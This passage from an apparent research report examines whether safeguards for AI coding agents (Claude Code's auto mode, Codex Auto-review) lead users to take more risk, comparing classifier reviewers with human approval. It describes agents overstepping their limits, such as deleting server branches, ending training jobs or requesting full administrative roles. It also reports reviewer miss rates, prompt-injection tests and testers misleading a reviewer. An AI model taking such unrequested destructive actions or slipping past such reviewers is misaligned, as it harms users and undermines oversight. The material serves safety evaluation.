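The studies that best account for who chooses to use a security tool provide the least evidence about how antivirus software affects risk-taking. Jardine's survey provides the strongest sign that antivirus users compensate by taking more risks, but it can't show how large the response was or rule out that people who chose the product already differed from those who didn't. This evidence gives a company reason to look for compensation, but it doesn't provide a value of f that the company could apply to its own developers.

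Agent safeguards offer a better way to test whether protection makes people less careful. Auto mode is now the default, so using it is weaker evidence of a person's appetite for risk than buying antivirus software is. But turning it off is still a choice, and a comparison that leaves out the people who do so would again confuse the safeguard's effect with the risk attitudes of those who chose to keep it.

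## Measuring the safeguard against the human review it replaces

The expected safety change in Evans's formula depends on how well people reviewed an agent's actions before the safeguard replaced them. A company therefore needs to measure both the safeguard's catch rate and the human reviewers', ideally on the same actions. Anthropic published such a comparison in August 2026, and auto mode did far better than people.

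### What happens to an action in auto mode

Most actions never reach auto mode's reviewer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks each action against a fixed list of safe ones, such as reading a file or searching the project, and runs any match immediately. It also immediately runs actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. Edits to files inside the project folder skip review too, because the user can inspect them later in the version history.

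Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer go to the reviewer, a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier. The command that deletes branches on the team's server is one of these. The classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. Actions that pass this check run, and for the rest the classifier reasons through the same evidence more slowly and makes the final decision.

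The slower check is meant to spare users needless blocks, but it also lets more overreach through. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. With both checks, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of those cases.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page from reaching the classifier. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

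In the branch example, the classifier receives the request "clean up old branches" and a command that deletes branches on a shared server. If it blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, such as deleting only the local branches. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the programmer can find the blocked command in a list of recent denials and approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the approval prompts return.

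She can also set limits in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send changes to the server, even though it would normally allow them. That limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a permanent deny rule for anything that must never happen.

Auto mode replaces the human reviewer and also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant. Such a question would help with a request like "Clean up old branches". A comparison of auto mode with manual approval therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

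### What happens to an action in Codex

Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox, where it can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without review but has no network access by default. To act outside the sandbox, for example to delete branches on the server, the agent must ask for permission. Normally the user reviews that request. With Auto-review on, it goes to a second agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.

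This reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI, it usually receives the output of relevant commands as well as the user's messages, and it can look things up without changing anything. If it refuses an action, the main agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse again.

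The sandbox limits the damage even if the agent or the reviewer badly misjudges a situation, and the reviewer handles the exceptions that useful work requires. Neither protects files inside the sandbox, so if the project folder holds the only copy of a document, the agent can delete it without review.

Some evidence of how well the two layers work came in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when people had given Codex full access with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review on (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). We can't tell from these reports how much the layers reduce the risk without knowing how many people work that way.

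### How carefully people answer prompts

Researchers studied careless approval in web browsers and phone apps long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work. Few people pay attention to the permissions an app requests when they install it. Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog out of habit if it looks like ones they already know. But Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design, so a human catch rate depends on the particular prompt as much as on the person reading it.

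Hossain and colleagues showed how much the approval prompt can affect people's review of an agent's requests. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 24% among volunteers who saw the user's original instruction, the steps that had led to the request and a plain statement of what it would do.

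The better prompt raised the human catch rate from 45% to 76%. It also raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved fewer of the safe requests (86%, compared with 92%). Each version had only 20 participants. Both catch rates are probably higher than they would be at work, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are dangerous and people have less reason to expect trouble.

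*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. A developer may read every line of an agent's code and still approve, without close scrutiny, a command that deletes a colleague's branch, because the deletion doesn't appear in the code.

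Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems and face more prompts.

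These are self-reports, and a quick approval isn't always a mistake. Fewer developers said they often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review (21%) than said the same of access to the internet and connected tools (36%).

In many cases there is no human review to replace. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

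### Anthropic's comparison

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

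The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to calculate how often both caught a command and how often both missed one.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. This fits the earlier suggestion that the mistakes an automatic reviewer misses are also the hardest for people to see, although the 5% figure represents only six refusals.

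The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, while auto mode's stayed the same. The fall may reflect habituation, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts faster from the start.

### How far the result applies to real work

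The testers had nothing of their own to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and no colleague would have to repair the damage. Egelman and Schechter's experiment with a borrowed laptop had the same weakness. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

Lower stakes probably don't explain the whole gap. If developers at work were four times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still catch only 54%. Even with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers caught only 76%, on a different set of requests. So auto mode probably beats ordinary prompt-clicking at stopping plainly dangerous commands, but these figures don't show that it is six or seven times better in real use.

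The commands may have favoured auto mode because the research company inserted them into the session, so they didn't arise from the tester's task. Real overreach usually looks like a plausible next step, as the branch deletion did. An automatic reviewer that compares each action with the user's request should catch an unrelated dangerous command more easily than one that almost fits the request.

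The published results also don't include how often either reviewer would have refused harmless commands in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, but it would be useless because the agent couldn't do any work. The 0.4% rate of false blocks from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocks harmless commands, but Anthropic measured it on an earlier version and on its own employees' work.

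Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex.

The two rates measure different kinds of decisions. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, and if 99% of them are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. Still, the contrast shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. A programmer may not notice that the thirtieth deletion command targets the server, but she might well object to a plan whose second step is "delete 40 branches on the team's server".

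The study therefore compared auto mode with one of the weaker forms of human review. It doesn't show that auto mode would do better than someone who checks a plan or looks closely at a few irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison, commenting on the study, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands.

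### Miss rates on other dangerous actions

Vendors have also tested their reviewers on several other sets of dangerous actions.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks that Apollo Research added to real sessions | 7% |
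| Auto-review | Invented cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Invented attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

Only the 52 cases in the first row came from agents that had really tried to overreach. They are the most relevant to the branch deletion, but there are few of them. Given sampling error alone, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

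The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. People caught some of these actions by definition, so the set can't provide a fair human catch rate to compare with auto mode's 83%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People who trust the classifier may phrase their requests more loosely, a form of risk compensation that would give it more ambiguous permissions to interpret.

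The improvement in the third row came from a two-week project with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Auto mode then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

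OpenAI measured safety and convenience on different data. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in employees' sessions, so it rarely blocks requests that users would allow. This is weak evidence of safety, because nearly all the requests were harmless and a careless reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous requests to measure what share Auto-review catches, so the company created artificial ones.

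The 0.7% miss rate in the last row covers attempts to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although it considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. The company's testers also found cases where they could mislead Auto-review into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

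In another test, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly by running 72 attacks through planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 in Codex with Auto-review.

This result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to the attacks. In bypass mode, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only about once in a thousand attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 with full access, 19% succeeded, so Codex's safeguards prevented roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

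### Harm in flagged sessions

Catch rates from tests don't show how much harm happens in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A language model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

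Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show the total harm under each mode, because they leave out how many sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flags three times as many in auto mode. The first two rows below are invented.

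| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions found | 63 | 72 |

Here a smaller share of flagged sessions turned out harmful in auto mode, but auto mode had more harmful sessions. If the monitoring flagged equal numbers of sessions in both modes, auto mode would have fewer than half as many harmful ones. In either case, the count would leave out harmful sessions that the monitoring never flagged. A safeguard that led people to delegate more could also lead to more sessions or longer ones, and this share wouldn't show the change.

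The users in the two groups may also have differed. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so its users had chosen it. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, and users who followed that advice would have had more valuable systems for an agent to damage, which could make manual approval look worse than it is. Some people in manual mode also had broad allow rules, so the comparison is with manual approval as people use it, not with someone reading every command.

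### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates by choosing harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scale or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones overall and 93% of those in clean-up tasks.

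More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think the 70% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, and they attribute the difference to the type of work. They ran the test in April or earlier, so it doesn't cover the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

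Ambiguous requests also give a person the greatest advantage over an automatic reviewer. The programmer who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether she meant the ones on the server, while the classifier has to infer it. If she reads the prompt, she needs no technical skill to see that the agent has misunderstood her. Anthropic's testers didn't have this advantage, because the planted commands were dangerous regardless of what anyone had meant.

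A larger test measured whether harm occurred rather than whether the reviewer caught each action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 682 programming tasks in which an agent that simply carried on would cause a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks when the agent ran without approval and in 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of a quarter. The share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57% to 44%.

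The researchers then tried 102 tasks in which the harm came from a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, so nothing in the command looked wrong. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks without approval and in 62.7% with auto mode. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode in the real Claude Code program, but with another company's agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The agent without approval ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference between its results and auto mode's. The study also includes a fairer comparison, which kept the software and both models the same and changed only the information available to the reviewer. When the reviewer could examine a command's effects in an isolated copy before deciding, harm fell from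 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. Much of what auto mode missed therefore couldn't be seen from the information it had, and a person reading the same command in a prompt would have missed it too.

Wu, Chen and colleagues left out Codex because most of the harms in their tasks would have happened inside its sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. For the same reason, Auto-review's 90.3% catch rate and auto mode's 83% don't show which product is safer. Auto-review's figure covers only actions for which the agent requests permission to go outside the sandbox, and the remaining harm depends on what the user keeps inside the sandbox.

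Before a company turns on a safeguard, it can estimate how often its developers and the automatic reviewer each catch dangerous commands in its own work. It could tell its developers to expect tests, then copy the tester study's method and occasionally replace a prompt's text with a dangerous command that never runs. Some of these commands should be close to what the developer actually requested but go beyond it, such as deleting the server's branches when she asked only about her own. The company would then give the automatic reviewer the same commands, along with a sample of harmless ones, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the reviewer's model.

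## Checking whether permissions widened after the safeguard arrived

A safeguard's high catch rate brings the expected benefit only if exposure stays about the same. To tell whether a safeguard changed what people let their agents do, a company has to know what they allowed without it and how fast that was already changing. Claude Code's usage data show that people were giving agents more freedom well before auto mode existed.

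### What people allowed without automatic review

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) came out in February, five weeks before auto mode. Among people who had signed up since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Anthropic suggests that people gradually came to trust the agent, but also notes that manual approval was the default, so some new users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start and taken time to change the settings. The people who reach 750 sessions may also be unusual. Someone who signed up in late September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach that number by mid-February, and such heavy users may have always disliked prompts.

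Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This suggests that experienced users had not simply become complacent. However, their most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who stop an agent because it is slow are watching it, but they may not be watching for harmful actions such as deleting a branch.

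People also left agents alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the increase. But in an interview published by Willison, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team mostly credited better models. She used to read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused, but delegated more as each generation improved.

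Use of agents was growing too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Permissions would therefore probably have widened during this period even without a safeguard.

### How prompts can widen permissions

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that runs a language such as Python. The latter is nearly as broad, because a Python script can delete branches too. If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of users with rules, just under a quarter of all active users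 wrote a very broad one.

A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The February study counted every session that ran without manual approval, however the user had arranged it, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that automatic approval had fallen.

OpenAI's staff avoided prompts in similar ways. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switched Codex to full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. A "sizable minority" of internal users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session without protections.

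Both companies argue that approval prompts drive people to widen permissions. A programmer who has to approve every step of a long job gets tired and writes a rule that covers far more than the job needs. If that is the main reason for wide permissions, a background safeguard should narrow them, because it removes the annoyance. Risk compensation would widen them instead. Both effects can occur in the same programmer. She may stop using bypass mode, which narrows her permissions, and then connect her agent to a database that she would previously have kept away from it.

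Auto mode narrows some permissions. While it is on, Claude Code ignores rules that allow all shell commands, languages such as Python, or scripts run through package managers, so these actions go to the classifier.

However, Claude Code doesn't delete the broad rules. According to Anthropic, they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Suppose a programmer switches to manual approval before working on a production system because she wants to check every command herself. If she once wrote a rule that allows Python, her agent's Python scripts will run without a prompt or a classifier check, and she may have forgotten the rule.

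A company therefore can't measure permissions just by counting the rules in its developers' settings files. Some of those rules have no effect in auto mode. Developers also have less reason to write new ones when few prompts appear, so a fall in new rules wouldn't show that they had become more cautious. Any change also has to be compared with the trend before the safeguard. In June, the share of users with a shell rule was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have risen by about 25 points by December even without the safeguard.

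### What developers say they would allow

Researchers often predict that protective tools will lead people to delegate too much. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of AI agents that would manage people's privacy, warns that users may "over-trust, over-delegate" and stop noticing mistakes, but it didn't measure whether this happens.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, come closer to measuring whether permissions widen when safeguards are present. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions.

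This answer is what risk compensation predicts, but it doesn't show how much more these people would grant, or that they would be wrong to do so, because the total risk might still fall. The survey also didn't separate feeling protected from being protected, which would take something like the two-by-two trial described earlier.

More people said they responded to firm boundaries, with 82.2% citing a controlled or isolated environment and 81.3% citing clearly limited access. This is mildly reassuring, because an enforced boundary is usually more dependable than a reviewer that might misjudge an action. However, three interviewees said they also paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment. One recalled giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, then finding that it had changed others too.

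About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to understate this. The change could reflect habituation, growing trust or both. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

In the survey, 61.7% of people also said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, although 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it than other actions. If people keep to these limits, a safeguard will lead them to widen permissions mainly for ordinary work. But some of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues often approved access to sensitive files without close review, so questionnaire answers may be a poor guide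 to what people approve at work.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that trust also depended on the task. Twenty computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday jobs. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.1 out of 5), and that was also when they most wanted it to ask first (4.65 out of 5). Checking which version of an assignment to submit carried higher stakes but did not cause the same drop in trust, perhaps because the students could verify the answer. If developers behave similarly, a company that looks only at the average number of permissions could miss a large increase for one kind of task.

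The survey's participants volunteered through professional contacts and social media, and they described their behaviour from memory. An experiment can instead record what people approve.

### An experiment with three permission designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions, 11 were required for the day's goals and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

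One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

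The reviewer's decisions came from a language model that had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.

| | Approved every action | Automatic reviewer | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
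| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |
| All overreach actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% (148 of 245) |

People who wrote their own rules let through the most overreach. Only 10 of their 140 rules were "allow", and 114 were "ask". Most of the overreach happened because they said yes when the agent asked for permission, so a company that inspected only these rules would have thought its users were cautious.

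The 66.8% covers only the prompts that people saw, which depended on the rules they had set. For example, ten of the 35 people in this group had chosen "never" for private information, so they never saw the request to read private messages. Of the 23 who had chosen "ask", 17 approved it, or 74%, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. But the 74% excludes the ten people most opposed to such requests. Among all 35, including the two who had chosen "allow", the agent read the messages in 19 cases, or 54%.

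Selection therefore explains only about half of the gap for that action. The bottom row of the table avoids this problem because it includes every overreach action, whether or not the participant saw a prompt. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules still blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than people with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

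Another concern is that, after randomly assigning people to all three groups, the study added more people only to the group that wrote rules. But the result was similar among the people from the first stage alone, though only 16 of them were in the group that wrote rules.

The experiment can't show why this group approved more. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, as control over publication seemed to do in the privacy experiments. Some approvals also contradicted people's earlier views. Before the task, everyone had said how they would want an agent to handle some example actions. The group that wrote rules later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had said an agent should never take, and approved 24.

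For background safeguards, the more useful comparison is between the automatic reviewer and approval of every action. The study randomly assigned people to these groups, and both saw prompts for all seven overreach actions. People with the reviewer approved 46.1% of these prompts, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action. Risk compensation would produce a difference in this direction, but the study's other comparisons have margins of error of about 11 or 12 points, so a gap of less than six could easily be chance.

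The automatic reviewer didn't make people more alert to the remaining prompts either. Seven of the ten prompts they saw were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people asked to approve every action, but they caught no more of it than that group did. Eighteen actions may be too few for people to grow tired of prompts, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in longer use. It does show the weakness of a reviewer that passes every doubtful action to the user, since this one flagged all of the overreach and nearly half of it still ran.

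Participants in all three groups reported high control, and ratings of control, effort and understanding did not differ reliably between groups. How in control people felt therefore didn't match how much overreach they stopped. A company that surveyed its developers about how safe or in control they felt could get the same answers from teams with very different levels of protection.

The study used a simulated day with no real money or data at stake. Its participants weren't programmers, and each spent only about 11 minutes on it. It also couldn't show whether people give an agent more access over time, because everyone's agent attempted the same 18 actions.

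### How vendors changed the defaults

The vendor of a background safeguard can see how often the safeguard blocks actions and how well it performs in tests. The vendor can also widen permissions for far more people than any single user can by changing the default, as Anthropic did in less than five months.

| Date in 2026 | Change to auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
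| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 7 August | No extra charge for the classifier on individual and Team plans |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on those plans |
| Late October | Default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans |
| By November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider |

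The dates of the preview and the wider release come from Anthropic's original announcement. The latest default does not apply to organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law (HIPAA). Their sessions still start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

Whether the new default widened permissions depends on what people would have done under the old one. Newcomers used to start with manual approval, and in the February study they let the agent run without it in only about a fifth of their sessions. Newcomers now start with agents that work without routine prompts, before they have seen the kinds of mistakes agents make. If the new default increases anyone's exposure, newcomers are likely to be the most affected.

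Vonk (2026), a developer, raises a similar concern in the blog post *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. Vonk chose auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility if it went wrong, but points out that a default also covers people who never thought about it. Vonk also gave up plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, and moved all work into auto mode. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so dropping plans may remove more human judgement than dropping prompts does. Vonk is only one developer, but a company should check whether its own staff have also stopped using plan mode, which a count of allow rules wouldn't show.

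Claude Code also offers auto mode in its approval prompts. When a user in manual mode is asked to approve a shell command, one option approves it and turns auto mode on. When she approves a plan, she can choose in the same prompt to start work in auto mode. The first time an agent in auto mode tries to read a file outside the project folder, she can allow all such reads from then on or block them all. These prompts are convenient, but she has to make a lasting decision while she is trying to get something else done.

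*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents earn greater autonomy by demonstrating reliability, rather than receiving it by default. Anthropic could reply that it changed the default only after months of testing, in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But those tests measured auto mode's performance across many users, so they don't show whether an agent is reliable with a particular company's systems, or whether a new user can tell when it isn't.

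OpenAI openly wants to give agents more freedom. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as expanding what Codex can do without human intervention. They hope people will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, and suggest this could happen as soon as late 2026. When they wrote this in April, Auto-review already accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI, and its share was growing.

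The vendors' most striking figures don't show that people took more risk. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Removing prompts would produce large changes like these even if everyone gave their agents the same jobs and access as before. The figures are evidence of compensation only if people also use the uninterrupted time to hand over work they would otherwise have kept.

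### How employers responded

Some employers did hand over more work. The clearest sign that a safeguard led an employer to allow something it had previously refused comes from Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Security and legal considerations had ruled out running agents without permission checks there, but with auto mode, engineers leave research agents running overnight. One of them, Kai Zhou, usually has three or four sessions open at once and described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. He said, "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload."

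This doesn't necessarily mean that Nuro's risk rose. The research agents try to improve a measurable score, and engineers there block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders, in their settings. Zhou also returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. But an agent that works for seven hours with nobody awake to interrupt it has more chances to do damage than one that stops for approval every few minutes.

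At Gusto, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic says prompt fatigue had been pushing engineers there towards bypass mode, so the switch to auto mode may have narrowed what their agents could do. But Martin Emde, who works on the company's AI tools, said that seeing auto mode block at the right time "gives us the confidence to move quickly". Work across several projects, which used to stall while the agent waited for folder access, now runs without interruption. Emde's remark suggests that an occasional visible block can reassure people rather than make them wary.

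His colleague Chad Kunsman still switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, and checks each action by hand. He weighs the time saved against how likely the agent is to make a mistake and how bad it could be. A careful user should do this, provided that no forgotten allow rule takes effect again after the switch.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February and connected it to the company's main systems, including those for sales, customer support and data storage. Auto mode didn't exist until March, so it can't have prompted the decision to give everyone an agent. The company later made auto mode everyone's default. Evan Magnussen, its platform engineering manager, says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours, and that the research-heavy stages of the company's development process weren't possible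 before. He made one firm exception and set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, which is also where Zhou and the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study were most cautious.

Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these accounts are more likely to describe successes than accidents. They are still useful, because a company that boasts of handing over more work has no obvious reason to invent evidence that it is more exposed.

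Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If auto mode caused the whole increase and each change carried the same risk as before, exposure would have risen by about a quarter. But these users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive. Some of the extra output may also come from finishing the same jobs without waiting for approval. Pull requests are also a poor measure of the most serious risks, because a developer can give an agent the password to a production database without submitting any more of them.

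Almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, according to staff whom Willison interviewed at a conference. The actions it has blocked there give an idea of how much access those agents have. One agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete work in a way that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Another needed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. If auto mode had missed either action, the damage could have been very expensive. A company can use its own list of blocked actions to find access that an agent has but doesn't need.

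### Looking for a change after the safeguard arrived

Public reports seldom contain enough information to test a safeguard by counting accidents before and after it was introduced. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents recorded up to June 2026, but the reports rarely described approval requirements consistently enough to compare them. The paper could distinguish only between agents that involved a person at every step and agents that acted on their own between steps.

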